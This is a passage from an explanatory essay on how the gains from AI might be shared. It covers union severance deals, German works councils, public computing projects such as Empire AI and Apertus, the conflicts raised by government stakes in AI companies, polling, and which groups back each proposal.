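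A union contract can direct money to the people who lose most. In 2023 the Culinary Union, which represents casino and hotel workers in Las Vegas, won severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates a member's job. Someone with ten years' service would get $20,000 on losing the job, about a thousand times one person's yearly dividend from a 10 per cent stake in Anthropic. The employer pays, and the union can strike if the next contract is worse, as the longshoremen could in 1960.

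Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. German law lets employees elect a works council even where there is no union, and an employer generally needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration board, before it installs technology that can monitor staff. American workers have no comparable right.

Severance pay and works councils make AI less threatening, but they don't give people a reason to want it. Still, the longshoremen needed little more than such protections to accept machines that also made their work easier.

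### Public computers and public models

Most universities can't afford the chips that AI companies use. In 2024, New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched Empire AI, a computing centre in Buffalo that several public and private universities share. The state provided $275 million of the centre's original budget of about $400 million, and universities and donors provided the rest. The centre's first machine was working by the end of 2024.

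California's CalCompute is at a much earlier stage. Under SB 53, the state's AI safety law, a 14-member group would plan a public computing cluster and report by January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work. Unions would have three of the seats, giving workers more say than most Chilean workers had over Cybersyn.

These projects benefit researchers first, and they are small. Amazon's planned investment in Pennsylvania is fifty times Empire AI's original budget. A government could go further and build its own model, as Switzerland did in 2025 when two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus and its training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so the total was about 6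 × 10²⁴, below the 10²⁵ threshold at which Sanders and Casar's bill would pause development.

AI safety advocates could reasonably fear that public models would add another competitor to a race they want to slow. A model the size of Apertus hardly adds to that race, and public computers can help academics check what companies claim about their products. But few people will give up ChatGPT for a much weaker model, so a modest public project leaves companies in control of the AI that most people use. A government that wanted to change this would have to compete with those companies for chips and researchers, which would make the safety advocates' objection much stronger.

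### Would a government that owns AI shares regulate them?

Axios points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in deciding whether to limit a model's release. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) argues that the government would also have reason to make sure the companies never failed. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from bailing them out, but a later Congress could still bail them out with other money.

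If a safety rule reduced the companies' value by $200 billion, Sanders's fund would lose $100 billion. At a 5 per cent payout, it would distribute $5 billion less each year, or about $15 less per American. Most voters could accept that, but it might be harder for a Congress that had already promised the $5 billion to schools or hospitals.

Sanders sees the shares as a means of control. His commissioners would use their votes to block harmful decisions, and he says the public must be able to slow AI down, though he also told reporters "I'm not a Luddite", according to Fortune (2026). Control can conflict with sharing the gains, because a commission that slowed AI might also reduce the payments. The votes also wouldn't cover decisions made by companies that use AI. Owning half of Anthropic would not give the public a vote on whether an insurance company replaces its clerks.

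Governments have handled this conflict of interest before by separating ownership from regulation. Norway owns two thirds of the oil company Equinor, but a separate public agency regulates safety on its platforms. Congress did something similar in 1974 when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Even a government that owns no shares in a company has a financial interest in it, because it taxes the company's profits.

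On the right, the investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned instead that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and give the state too much power over information, as Fortune (2026) reported. An independent regulator would not address that objection. A small or non-voting stake might, but it would not give the public the control that Sanders wants.

### Popular, but who would campaign for it?

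In a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, 69 per cent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. Support was still 64 per cent when the question named Sanders as a backer (InvestmentNews, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*, 2026). Support may fall once people hear how the idea would affect their pension funds.

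Republicans' and Democrats' views of public ownership may depend on who proposes it. In August 2025, after Trump had taken a 9.9 per cent government stake in the chip maker Intel, The Washington Times (2025) reported a poll in which 83 per cent of Republicans supported government stakes in American companies. In the same poll, 51 per cent of Democrats opposed them, even though Sanders was in favour. Few Republicans would have expected to support public ownership if a Democratic president had suggested it. The poll did not ask about AI companies.

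Organised support is distributed quite differently from public opinion.

| Proposal | Who pays | When people benefit | Organised supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of AI companies | Shareholders | When the companies pay dividends | Sanders named none when he announced it |
| A small voluntary stake | The companies that give shares | When the fund pays out | OpenAI |
| Tax on AI use | AI companies and their customers | Once the government spends the money | No major union campaign; OpenAI and Anthropic call it an option |
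| 32-hour week | Employers, unless output rises | Over four years | AFL-CIO and car workers |
| Severance for lost jobs | Employers | When the job goes | Unions in the affected workplaces |
| Public computing | Taxpayers and donors | Once the machines are running | Universities and some campaign groups |

Unions have put more effort into hours and contracts, where their own members gain, than into a fund that pays everyone equally. Few people will come to a meeting over $21 a year. More might come for $1,000, but a payment that large would require half the companies' value, which the companies would defend, and Sanders complains that their election spending already gets in the way of negotiations. Building trades members would do the same work whoever owned the shares, so their unions could support a public stake without giving up much, but they could just as easily ignore it.
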